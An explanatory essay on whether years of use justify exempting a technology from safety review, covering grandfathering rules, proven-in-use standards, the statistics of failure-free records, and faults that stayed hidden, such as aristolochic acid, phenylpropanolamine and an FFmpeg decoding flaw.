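# Does a long track record of use justify exempting a technology from safety scrutiny?

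## What does it mean to exempt a technology because it has long been in use?

Laws and technical standards often set looser requirements for a technology that has been in use for years than for a new one. In the United States, an old cigarette brand stays on sale without the review that a new brand must pass, and a chemical plant may fit an instrument that no assessor has certified if its engineers can document how it has performed. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply the same idea to AI law by letting many years of established use count as a sign that a system is too simple to be "AI" in the legal sense. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the length of use "should be irrelevant here".

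Whether a technology's track record matters depends on the basis for the exemption. Grandfathering exempts a product from a new rule because it existed before a set date, whatever its record. A proven-in-use argument treats the record of how the product behaved as evidence that can stand in for other proof of safety. Substantial equivalence lets a new product through because it resembles one already on the market. People often confuse the three, usually by saying "it has been around for years", but only the proven-in-use argument relies directly on what happened during those years.

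### A date is not evidence

Tobacco is the clearest example. An American manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new tobacco product. FDA's *Establishing That a Tobacco Product Was Commercially Marketed in the United States* (2023) describes an exemption for any product that was on the market, including test markets, on 15 February 2007. The agency reads the date literally, so a cigarette first offered to shops that day qualifies, as does one that had been selling for fifty years. A cigarette sold only from 1950 to 2006 does not qualify, regardless of what anyone learned about it in those years.

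To confirm that a tobacco product is exempt, a manufacturer submits dated invoices, advertisements, catalogue pages or bills of lading showing when it was on the market, but no data on toxicity or disease. A cigarette's fifty-year record would hardly justify an exemption on safety grounds, since it is largely a record of lung cancer and heart disease, but the exemption still applies. FDA replaced the term "grandfathered" with "pre-existing" in August 2022, according to its *Pre-Existing Tobacco Products*.

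An exemption based on a cutoff date can even cover a technology that nobody has used yet. *Road vehicles* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for car electronics, exempts systems that carmakers had released for production before its publication and also those "already under development". It therefore exempts a half-finished braking controller that has never been on the road, as well as one that has been in use for ten years.

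European lawmakers drew a similar line for AI in July 2026. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, in fields that include employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026), a law firm's summary of the latest amendments. For systems in those fields, the duties begin on 2 December 2027. Under the amending text (Council of the European Union, 2026), a provider that has lawfully put even one unit on the market before that date, if only a day before, may keep selling units of the same type and model with no added obligations. This exemption lasts as long as the design stays the same.

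None of this makes grandfathering irrational. Lawmakers have economic reasons for it, but a reason of cost is not a finding about safety.

### What a record has to contain

Arguing from the record itself takes much more work. IEC 61508 is an international family of standards for electronic systems meant to prevent accidents, such as the circuit that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Components in such a circuit are normally formally assessed. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), guidance from an industry body, covers components that the plant knows well but nobody has assessed. The user then needs recorded hours in use, firmware revision records, evidence that the old application is clearly comparable with the new one, and a formal system for gathering reliability data. That system must distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones, because a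 bare count of "valve faults" would combine shut-off valves that close unnecessarily, which is a nuisance, with those that stay open when they should close, which can kill people. The 61508 Association calls the requirements "very demanding" and cautions users to study the clauses before choosing this route.

Aviation has a version of the same idea, called service history. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) examined it for the US Federal Aviation Administration in their *Software Service History Handbook*. They started from DO-178B, then the main standard for airborne software, which defined service history as a continuous period in which the software runs in a known environment while someone records its successive failures. They wrote that the concept is fairly simple in theory but had proved "extremely problematic" in practice, because applicants could not easily measure past performance or show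 that it was relevant to the new use.

That definition contains most of the terms needed to judge long use. *Service history* is the documented record of how much a product has been used, under what conditions, and with what failures. Even a very old product has no service history if nobody kept the records.

*Exposure* is the amount of relevant use behind the record. The right unit depends on the product and may be hours, miles, patients, loans or conversations. The wrong unit can make a record look more extensive than it is. For example, if a relief valve sits on a tank for ten years and the pressure never rises enough to open it, the valve has shown that it can resist rust for ten years, but it has had no exposure to the excess pressure it is meant to relieve.

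The *operating conditions* of a track record are the inputs, loads, users and surroundings in which the technology was used. Ferrell and Ferrell separate the people, procedures and operating modes from the computing hardware, since software that behaves well with one crew or on one processor may not do so with another. For a proven-in-use argument, ISO requires that a candidate's definition and conditions of use be identical, or very nearly identical, to those of a product already in operation.

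A track record also depends on *detection probability*, the chance that a failure, once it happens, is noticed, recorded and traced to its cause. Suppose a heart medicine sometimes causes heart attacks in people who already have heart disease. The doctor notices the attack but already feared one in this patient, so the doctor attributes it to heart disease and the medicine's record shows no failure.

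A *latent fault* is a defect that has not yet caused a recognised failure. The conditions that would trigger a failure may not have arisen, or the defect may already be causing harm that people attribute to something else. Car engineers use the term more narrowly. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, defines a fault as latent when no safety mechanism detects it and the driver does not perceive it within a set interval.

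Under DO-178B, the acceptability of a service-history argument depends on six things: the actual error rate, whether the software stayed under version control, whether problem reporting worked, how stable and mature the software was, whether the old environment is relevant, and how later modifications affected the software. Most of these help establish whether the failure count is meaningful.

### Borrowing from an older product

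Many medical devices in the United States are assessed by their "substantial equivalence" to another product. The manufacturer picks a "predicate", a similar device that is legally on the market, and argues that the new device is at least as safe and effective. The predicate may have been on sale before 28 May 1976, or may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device.

If the predicate was thoroughly tested, some of that evidence therefore applies to a new device that closely resembles it. If the predicate was merely old, the new device inherits its legal status and perhaps a latent fault. *Premarket Notification Review Program*, an FDA document on the procedure, notes that too narrow a reading would put newcomers who make an old type of device at a disadvantage against established firms, while too broad a reading would let devices with new or different risks onto the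 market without adequate control.

One exemption can also support another. A tobacco product that qualifies only by its date may serve as the predicate, the product against which a newer one is compared, although FDA asks for a statement that the older product was not exclusively in a test market. A cigarette sold only in a brief trial in a few shops can therefore skip review itself but not serve as a predicate. This restriction gives a little weight to how much a product was used, but doesn't consider how its users fared.

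### Exemption and lighter scrutiny

A full exemption removes a check on an old product, while lighter scrutiny, which is easily mistaken for exemption, keeps the check in a weaker or narrower form. Bruce Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, found both in American environmental regulation, which often grandfathers existing products and pollution sources and in other cases gives them another kind of transition relief.

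Even a full exemption applies only to particular requirements. Pre-existing cigarettes need no authorisation before sale, but the rest of the tobacco law still applies to them. The ISO car-electronics standard uses both full exemption and lighter scrutiny. It exempts the old system outright, but if a carmaker later alters that system, it calls for safety work tailored to the change. Substantial equivalence is a form of lighter scrutiny, since the regulator still reads a file and can refuse.

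A proven-in-use argument, done properly, is arguably not an exemption, because the technology is supposed to meet the same requirements through different evidence. Under DO-178B, an applicant who relies on service history must still show that the software meets the standard's objectives, and Ferrell and Ferrell expected that many would have to add other evidence to do so.

The law can also favor a long-used technology less directly, through the burden of proof. Peter Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, observed that American law mostly sets standards for old risks and screens new ones. Under standard setting, a business can carry on until the regulator justifies a restriction. Under screening, the business must first show that its product is acceptable. Huber gave the example of benzene, a chemical that industry had used for generations. In 1980 the Supreme Court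 held that the workplace safety agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could tighten the limit on benzene. The FDA, by contrast, can reject a new food additive without demonstrating any risk, on the grounds that the maker has not proved it safe. Benzene was never exempt from regulation, but when information is scarce, placing the burden of proof on the regulator can protect a technology nearly as much as an exemption would.

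Rules also differ in how much a product may change before it loses its exemption. The FDA treats a tobacco product as new after any modification, even to a single ingredient. The Council of the European Union requires a "significant" design change before a high-risk AI system loses its exemption. A looser test allows an exempt product to differ more from the version people actually used.

### Safe, effective, fair

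Track records also differ in whether they show safety, effectiveness or fairness. A product is safe if it does not injure people, effective if it does what its maker promises, and fair if it does not treat some groups worse than others without good reason. A product can have one of these properties without the others, and the law distinguishes between them. American device makers argue equivalence on safety and effectiveness. The European Commission names health, safety and fundamental rights as distinct things that the AI Act protects, and the Council of the European Union lists bias among the risks of high-risk systems, alongside poor robustness and accuracy.

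Long use tests these properties very unevenly. When a ladder collapses and injures someone, the failure is obvious. A useless cough syrup is harder to detect, because most people with coughs get better anyway and may then recommend the syrup to friends. A credit score that is too hard on one group is also hard to detect, because each rejected applicant sees only one decision, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of decisions by group. Decades of use might therefore be good evidence that a ladder is sturdy but almost no evidence that a syrup works or that a credit score is fair. With many old American drugs, the unchecked question was whether they worked. With old buildings, it was whether they would stand up in an earthquake, and with credit scores, a good part of it is fairness.

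### Why trust long use, and why doubt it

The best simple argument for trusting long use is that it tests a technology on more people, and in more conditions, than any trial could. A clinical trial might enrol a few thousand volunteers and follow them for a year or two. After thirty years on sale, a drug has been taken by pregnant women, people with failing kidneys, people on six other medicines and people who double the dose by mistake. No trial designer would think of all those combinations or get permission to test them. A fault that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear in a test of ten thousand, but it will appear many times in a billion. If the harm is also easy to see, a long record without reports of it gives regulators valuable evidence of safety.

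Peter Huber considered a related argument, that the law treats old risks more leniently because they are familiar and so well understood. He objected that information is a problem even for hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. This objection suited his view that the law unduly favoured old products over new ones, but the history of asbestos supports it. Builders and shipyards relied on asbestos for decades, and the cancers it causes typically appear decades after a worker breathes in the fibres, often long after the worker has left the job.

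An absence of recorded failures may mean that none occurred or that nobody was in a position to see them. More years of use do not necessarily help to distinguish the two. If the probability of detecting a failure is close to zero, a second decade doubles the exposure but adds almost no information. It would help more to know who was looking, what they would have counted as a failure, and whether known failures of that kind were recorded.

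## How much safety can years without a failure prove?

If a product has run for years without a recorded failure, and someone was watching closely enough to record any that happened, we can use statistics to estimate how high its failure rate might still be. This estimate depends on the product's exposure rather than its age, and for the most serious hazards it provides much less assurance than most people would guess.

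### The rule of three

If a product fails at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour, its chance of surviving a short interval of h hours is about 1 − rh. To survive T hours, it must survive T/h of these intervals in a row, which has a probability of about (1 − rh)^(T/h). This approaches e^(−rT) as the intervals get shorter.

A clean record is evidence against any failure rate that would have made such a record unlikely, and statisticians usually count a chance below 5% as unlikely. At a constant failure rate r, the chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or about 3, so at any rate above 3/T the product would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Zero failures in T hours therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that r is below 3/T. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/T.

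The same arithmetic works for products that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown circuit. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both versions. For example, to support a failure probability below one in 1,000 demands, an engineer needs 3,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%.

Ten million hours without a failure bounds the failure rate at 3 in 10 million per hour. Civil aviation rules are far stricter. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, they translate into a probability of catastrophic failure of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Showing that from a failure-free record takes about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years for one unit running continuously.

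A shorter record can't separate good products from bad ones at this level. A product that exactly meets the aviation target has a 99% chance of running 10 million hours without a failure. A product ten times worse has a 90% chance, and even one a hundred times worse has a 37% chance.

### Failures that nobody records

The bound so far assumes that someone notices every failure. If each failure instead has probability d of being recorded, independently of the others, then recorded failures arrive at a rate of dr. The chance of no recorded failures in T hours is e^(−drT), and the bound becomes 3/(dT).

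If each failure has only a 10% chance of being recorded (d = 0.1), the 10 million hours support only a failure rate below 3 in a million per hour, a limit ten times weaker than if every failure were recorded. At that rate, the product would have failed about 30 times on average, with a 5% chance that none of the failures was recorded. Demonstrating the aviation target would now take 30 billion hours, or 3.4 million years for one unit.

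Nobody knows d exactly, so a careful assessor has to use the lowest value that the evidence doesn't exclude. Averaging d across different kinds of failure can also mislead. Suppose a machine can fail by stopping, which operators always notice, or by giving a slightly wrong reading, which they never notice. A clean record puts an upper limit of 3/T on the rate of stoppages but no limit on the rate of wrong readings.

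Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require perfect failure detection before anyone applies these formulas to software, including failures masked by other failures. This can be hard even with good logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

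Logs can also record that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor without this detail may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data conservatively.

### Even odds

A regulator usually cares less about the failure rate than about whether the next few years will pass without a failure. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that, for someone who starts out not knowing how reliable a product is, t hours without a failure give about even odds of another t hours without one.

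The reasoning is Bayesian. It starts with a "prior", a spread of probability over the possible failure rates, and reweights each rate by how well it predicts the record. The even-odds result comes from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from zero upwards as equally plausible beforehand. After t clean hours each rate has a weight of e^(−rt), and the chance of s more clean hours is the weighted average of e^(−rs):

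∫ e^(−r(t+s)) dr ÷ ∫ e^(−rt) dr = t/(t+s)

If a technology has been in steady use for some period without a failure, the odds are even that it will get through another period of the same length. Ten years without a failure, for example, give even odds of ten more. To be 99% confident of getting through a future period, one needs a failure-free record 99 times as long.

Statisticians have more than one way to express ignorance about the failure rate r. Another common choice, a prior proportional to 1/√r, favours low rates somewhat and raises the chance of another t hours without a failure from 50% to 71%. Both figures are far below what anyone would want from a reactor shutdown system.

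With a uniform prior, the 3/T bound can also be read the way people tend to read it, as a probability about the particular product. Ladkin and Littlewood, for example, describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. Without a prior, "95% confidence" only describes how rarely the method would give a wrong bound across many products.

### Can more testing close the gap?

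Also in 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. A single copy would have to run for an average of 1,141,550 years to produce one failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years.

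Engineers have hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. The estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data, and nobody can check that it does.

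Redundancy can make a system fail much less often if its parts fail independently. In one design, separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion.

But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli show how easily testers could miss this. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would think the system is over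 300 times safer than it is.

Slow systems are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time.

### What earlier evidence adds

Engineers usually know more about a product than its track record, including how simple it is, who built it and how thoroughly it was analysed. This evidence can greatly strengthen the conclusion drawn from years without a failure, but someone must first express it as a prior distribution, and a complete one contains far more detail than anyone can justify.

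One way to handle this is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses whichever prior fitting this statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

Bishop and colleagues apply it to products that may have no dangerous faults, so the assessor has to supply only the probability that a product has none. If that probability is 90%, then t hours without a dangerous failure give at least 94% confidence that the next 5t hours will also pass without one, no matter how the other 10% is spread over possible failure rates.

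The 94% can be checked by hand. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have probably escaped notice so far, yet frequent enough to probably cause a failure in the period ahead. Here that rate is about 0.37/t. A product with that fault has a 69% chance of running t hours without failure, and then an 84% chance of failing in the next 5t hours. The clean record lowers the probability that the fault exists from 10% to about 7%. Multiplying 7% by 84% gives a 6% risk of failure, which leaves a 94% chance of none.

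Most of that confidence was there before the product was used. After t hours without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident of another t only if they were 82% confident at the start that the product had no fault. To be 95% confident of another 100t, they must have started out about 95% confident, so the record adds almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues say their method "does not create evidence out of thin air".

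Growing sales weaken the prediction further when the record is measured in years. Suppose again that past use supports confidence in five times as much future use. If a manufacturer adds vehicles to a fleet at a steady pace, future years contain more driving than past ones, so each year without a failure supports confidence in only about 1.45 more years.

Thorough analysis might support a prior of 82% for a simple device with a narrow job, but Bishop and colleagues don't expect it to for a consumer car that drives itself on public roads using machine learning. A more modest claim, that the failure rate is very low rather than zero, can still help. They report that being 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than required would cut the necessary record from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million.

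Experts have also been badly wrong about systems they built with great care. Early Space Shuttle software, for example, had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. In the simplest form of the method, a single mishap removes all confidence. It proves that a fault exists, and the assessor has not stated how bad a fault could be.

The number of clean demands required can depend heavily on unexamined details of a prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, began with a uniform prior, under which 4,602 clean demands give 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure probability, and assumed the least favourable distribution within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,000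 and 47,000 clean demands, depending on where the ranges began and ended, so the uniform prior's shape within the ranges had lowered it by at least 34,000.

An assessor can also combine a record with evidence about a different part of the system. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with a complicated main channel and a very simple backup that only has to bring the system to a safe state. Suppose testing shows that the main channel fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and analysis leaves a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup is imperfect. Multiplying these two numbers gives one in a million. Because a perfect backup never fails, whatever the main channel does, this calculation doesn't need to assume that two flawed programs fail independently, an assumption Butler and Finelli rejected.

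The assessor must then add the chance of a mistake that disables both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. The chapter uses one in 100,000 for this, which brings the total to about 1.1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared mistake, so a longer record without failures in the main channel would hardly reduce the total.

### When an assumption breaks

Besides a constant failure rate, the 3/T bound requires that the product and its operating conditions stay the same, that the hours of exposure are independent of one another, and that someone notices every failure. The table shows what 10 million hours with no recorded failure can prove when one of these four conditions is not met and the others hold.

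| What breaks | Exposure that still counts | 95% bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million hours | 3 in 10 million |
| Nobody notices nine in ten failures | equivalent to 1 million hours | 3 in 1 million |
| An update changed the product, and the new version accounts for a tenth of the hours | 1 million hours | 3 in 1 million |
| The new site is always below freezing, as in 1% of past use | 100,000 hours | 3 in 100,000 |
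| 1,000 units all processed the same inputs in step | 10,000 hours | 3 in 10,000 |

In these cases some of the exposure is still useful, but Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe others where the record is worthless. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/T formula would put its chance of failing the next day at about 0.2% at most, when it was in fact certain to fail.

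Their other examples also show the limits of a record without failures. A program with a 16-bit counter can succeed 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A million copies that each run for an hour accumulate a million hours of use, but that total gives no assurance that any copy will last for two hours.

Daniels and Tudor argue that statistics borrowed from hardware rarely suit software, which doesn't corrode or wear out and whose probability of success can change from one run to the next. Littlewood's side argues that the randomness lies in the inputs, since nobody knows when one that causes a failure will arrive. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, and they warn that "plugging in the numbers" generally won't work.

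They describe a developer that assured assessors its software did not depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. No amount of use in places with a good signal would have revealed this dependence.

How often real products meet the conditions is still disputed. Ladkin and Littlewood think some protection systems do, because these systems return to a fixed starting state after each demand. They are much more doubtful about an operating system that runs for long periods on a sequence of inputs that will probably never recur. Most products that people defend with "it has been around for years" seem closer to the operating system.

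Developers usually fix a fault once they find it, so a track record can span different versions of a product. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix achieved nothing than to drop the failure and start counting again. With a uniform prior, this raises the total for the claim about 46 future demands from 4,602 demands to 9,229. Bishop and colleagues would count an older version's record towards a newer one if the developer can convincingly show that the changes did not reduce safety.

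Successes and failures may also cluster instead of occurring independently, as with a sensor that works all summer and fails all winter. A long streak without failure might then come from a good product, or from a poor one during a good spell. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that, under the least favourable assumptions about this dependence, further use without failure can eventually reduce confidence. If each use is independent, even a very good product should eventually fail, so a very long streak can start to suggest a good spell instead. Confidence can keep growing if the assessor also gives some weight to the possibility that the product has no faults.

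### What a failure costs

Suppose all the conditions hold, so that 10 million hours without a failure show that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10 million per hour. If a million households each use the product for 1,000 hours a year, that rate allows up to 300 failures in a billion hours of use. Asking for more evidence would waste money if a failure only froze the display until someone restarted the device, since at most about one household in 3,300 would have this minor annoyance each year. But the same record is also compatible with 300 house fires a year if each failure starts one.

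The mismatch is even greater for aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 3 million hours a year in total. The fleet could lose nearly one aircraft a year to this kind of failure at a rate of 3 in 10 million per hour, but would lose only one about every 330 years at the aviation target. The fleet would have to fly for a thousand years without a crash to demonstrate that target from service history alone.

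## How can a dangerous fault stay hidden through years of use?

A clean record only limits the failure rate to 3/(dT), where T is the exposure and d is the probability of detecting a failure. A dangerous fault can therefore stay hidden through years of use if either T or d is much smaller than people assume.

The relevant exposure T is small when the conditions that trigger the fault rarely arise. The detection probability d is small when the harm comes long after its cause, when the same harm is common for other reasons, when nobody records the outcome, or when another safeguard catches the failure before it hurts anyone. A fault can also stay hidden because nobody has yet looked hard enough. In that case, T is small if the fault only appears when somebody deliberately tries to trigger it, and d is small if the harm is already happening but nobody has counted it.

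### Triggers that ordinary use never supplies

A steel-framed office block can stand for decades before an earthquake first tests its joints, and a program can process billions of files before one makes it fail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in FFmpeg, a free software library that nearly every major video service relies on.

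In the common H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more pieces called slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to, and it marks positions that belong to no slice with the number 65,535. Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, so none of them gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so that the last one is number 65,535. When FFmpeg decodes that slice, it treats an empty position as part of the slice, writes data outside the memory set aside for it, and crashes.

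A flaw in the video library FFmpeg went unnoticed for 16 years. Ordinary viewing didn't test for it, because only frames with more than 65,535 slices trigger it, and probably almost none of the frames people watched had that many. Testers had also fed the library millions of randomly generated files, a method called fuzzing, without triggering the flaw. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack, so it is a better example of how long a fault can stay hidden than of how much harm one can do.

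### Two thousand years of aristolochic acid

Aristolochic acid occurs in plants of the birthwort family, which physicians have prescribed since about 200 BC. According to *Synthesis and Cytotoxicity Evaluation of Denitroaristolochic Acids*, Chinese doctors used them for coughs, asthma and pain, Roman doctors for gynaecological complaints, and Indigenous South Americans for snakebite. The acid can destroy the kidneys and cause cancer of the urinary tract, but doctors connected it with these diseases only in the 1990s.

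The connection emerged in Belgium, where doctors saw a group of young women whose kidneys were failing unusually fast. In 1993 the physician Jean-Louis Vanherweghem and colleagues reported that the women had taken slimming pills containing Chinese herbs. The pills should have contained *Stephania tetrandra* (Han Fang Ji in Chinese), but *Aristolochic Acid-Induced Nephrotoxicity* explains that someone had mistakenly substituted *Aristolochia fangchi* (Guang Fang Ji). Any reputation for safety that *Stephania tetrandra* had earned therefore did not apply to the pills, which contained a different plant with a similar name.

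The pattern was visible because the patients were young, the disease progressed quickly, the damage to the kidney tissue was distinctive, and they had all taken the same kind of pill. An older patient who had tried many remedies over a lifetime would have given a doctor far fewer clues.

Cancers of the upper urinary tract then turned up unusually often among the patients. Here the investigators had physical evidence, because fragments of aristolochic acid bind to DNA and stay attached as "adducts". *The growing use of herbal medicines* notes that cells repair these adducts poorly and that the adducts can persist for years. They can therefore do damage long after the last dose, which helps to explain why the cancers were delayed. They also let a pathologist identify the chemical in a tumour years later.

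Researchers found these adducts in the patients' tumours. *Chinese Herbs Containing Aristolochic Acid Associated with Renal Failure and Urothelial Carcinoma* combines this finding with evidence from people exposed to the acid in other ways, including users of herbal mixtures in Taiwan, herbalists who handled the plants at work, and farming villagers in the Danube valleys. Villagers there developed a kidney disease called Balkan endemic nephropathy, which *An Integrated View of Aristolochic Acid Nephropathy* attributes to food made with contaminated flour. The Belgian cases alone might have left some doubt about the cause, since people on a slimming course may take other drugs too, but those drugs could hardly explain the same illness in farmers who ate bread made with the flour.

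There had been warnings during the centuries of use. Traditional texts advised "cautious use" and told people not to take the plants for long. *Aristolochic Acid-Induced Genotoxicity and Toxicogenomic Changes in Rodents* lists a report of human poisoning from 1825, poisoned horses in the 1950s, and tumours in rats and mice in the 1980s.

But a healer could see within days whether a cough had eased, while a tumour might appear years later, and the patient might see a different doctor about it. That doctor had little reason to ask about an old cough remedy, especially since the public generally believed herbs were harmless. To find the link through use alone, somebody would have had to follow people who took the plants and people who didn't, and compare how many in each group fell ill, but nobody kept such records.

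Belgium, Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany have since banned medicines that contain aristolochic acid. In 2024, *Unveiling correlations between aristolochic acids and liver cancer* counted 47 products containing *Aristolochia* that were still registered in China.

When a product has a shorter history, a delay between use and harm also reduces how much of its past use can reveal the harm. Suppose a medicine causes cancer twenty years after people take it, and it has been on sale for thirty years, with sales rising steadily from zero. Only people who took it in the first ten years could have fallen ill by now. They account for (10/30)², or one ninth, of all the doses sold, so the other eight ninths can't have caused any cancers yet.

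### A stroke with other explanations

Phenylpropanolamine's danger stayed hidden even though the drug harmed people within days. Chemists first made it in 1910. It was a common cold remedy from the 1930s and also a popular diet aid from the 1940s, according to Mersfelder's *Phenylpropanolamine and stroke*. Companies sold billions of doses in the United States. In rare cases, the drug may cause a haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in or around the brain), perhaps by sharply raising blood pressure.

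People who have never taken phenylpropanolamine also have strokes, and nearly everyone catches colds, so a doctor could easily see no connection between a patient's stroke and a recently taken cold remedy. By 1990, medical journals had reported 24 cases of stroke in people who had taken the drug. Expert panels had recommended that FDA recognise it as safe and effective for blocked noses in 1976 and for weight control in 1982. FDA's *Safety of Phenylpropanolamine* (2000) reports that the agency never finalised that status because of the occasional stroke reports, but it let sales continue.

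A 1984 study found that strokes were 0.58 times as common among users as among other people. It was too small to show whether users had more strokes or fewer, since its results were compatible with any figure from 0.03 to 2.9. At the FDA's request, the manufacturers then arranged a larger study, led by researchers at Yale.

A trial would have needed a vast number of volunteers to detect such a rare event, so the Yale researchers started with people who had already had a stroke. Between December 1994 and July 1999 they recruited 702 patients aged 18 to 49 from 43 American hospitals, all with a first haemorrhagic stroke. For comparison they found 1,376 people of matching age and sex who had not had one. Interviewers asked everyone which medicines they had taken just before the stroke, or before the corresponding date. They checked the answers by asking to see the packages and showing people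 a book of package photographs.

Six of the 383 women with strokes had taken a diet pill containing phenylpropanolamine in the previous three days, while only one of the 750 women in the comparison group had. The odds ratio is (6/377) ÷ (1/749), or about 12, and 16.58 after adjustment for smoking, high blood pressure, race and education. No man in the study had taken the diet pills. The study found no statistically significant link for cold remedies as a whole, although the FDA saw a raised risk among women on their first day of use.

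The diet-pill result depends on seven women. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.51 to 182, and one more user in the comparison group would have halved the unadjusted odds ratio to about 6. People recovering from a stroke may also try harder than healthy people to remember what they took. The study makes a link likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Individual doctors were also unlikely to notice such small numbers. The 43 hospitals recruited only six such women in four and a half years, so at least 37 hospitals recruited none. But FDA staff estimated that the drug caused 200 to 500 strokes a year among Americans aged 18 to 49, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *PPA AER Underreporting Probable, NDAC Says In Vote Against GRAS Status*. If 200 a year occurred during the 1980s alone, the 24 published cases represent about one stroke in 80. The FDA had received other reports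 directly, but its advisers thought many cases had probably gone unreported.

In November 2000 the FDA asked companies to stop selling phenylpropanolamine, a drug used in decongestants and diet pills. Fleming (2001), in *Phenylpropanolamine and hemorrhagic stroke*, called this excessive, particularly for decongestants that people had "used safely" for many years. The evidence against the decongestants was weaker, but their years of use could not show that they were safe, because the diet pills had also been sold for decades before anyone measured their risk.

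### Failures that leave no record

A stroke at least brings the patient to a hospital, but a lender never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Its wrongful rejections therefore never appear in the record as errors, and d is zero for these mistakes.

A safeguard can also hide a fault if nobody records when it acts. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s, had software faults that hardware locks on an earlier model had kept harmless. The FFmpeg flaw also began as a harmless mistake. Programmers introduced the troublesome marker in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it. The previous seven years of use were evidence only about the code as it stood before that change.

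Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 dangerous failures and nobody logs its interventions. Operators then see only 1% of the failures, so the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record is 100 times what they think. If a designer removes the safeguard because of the machine's good record, accidents could become 100 times more frequent. Logging each intervention would avoid this by letting operators count the failures the safeguard stopped.

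### How hard has anyone looked?

A security flaw is a fault that an attacker can exploit on purpose. Ordinary users rarely trigger one by accident, so the useful measure of how well a technology has been tested is how hard skilled people have looked for such flaws.

Researchers have disagreed about whether searching for security flaws makes old software safer. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for years, which would mean that fixing them hardly reduces the number left. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority.

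"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" traced 140 security flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, reported over seven and a half years, back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were present in the first version studied, from May 1998, and half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years to be found. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model of the report dates suggested that people had found about 68% of the old flaws, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

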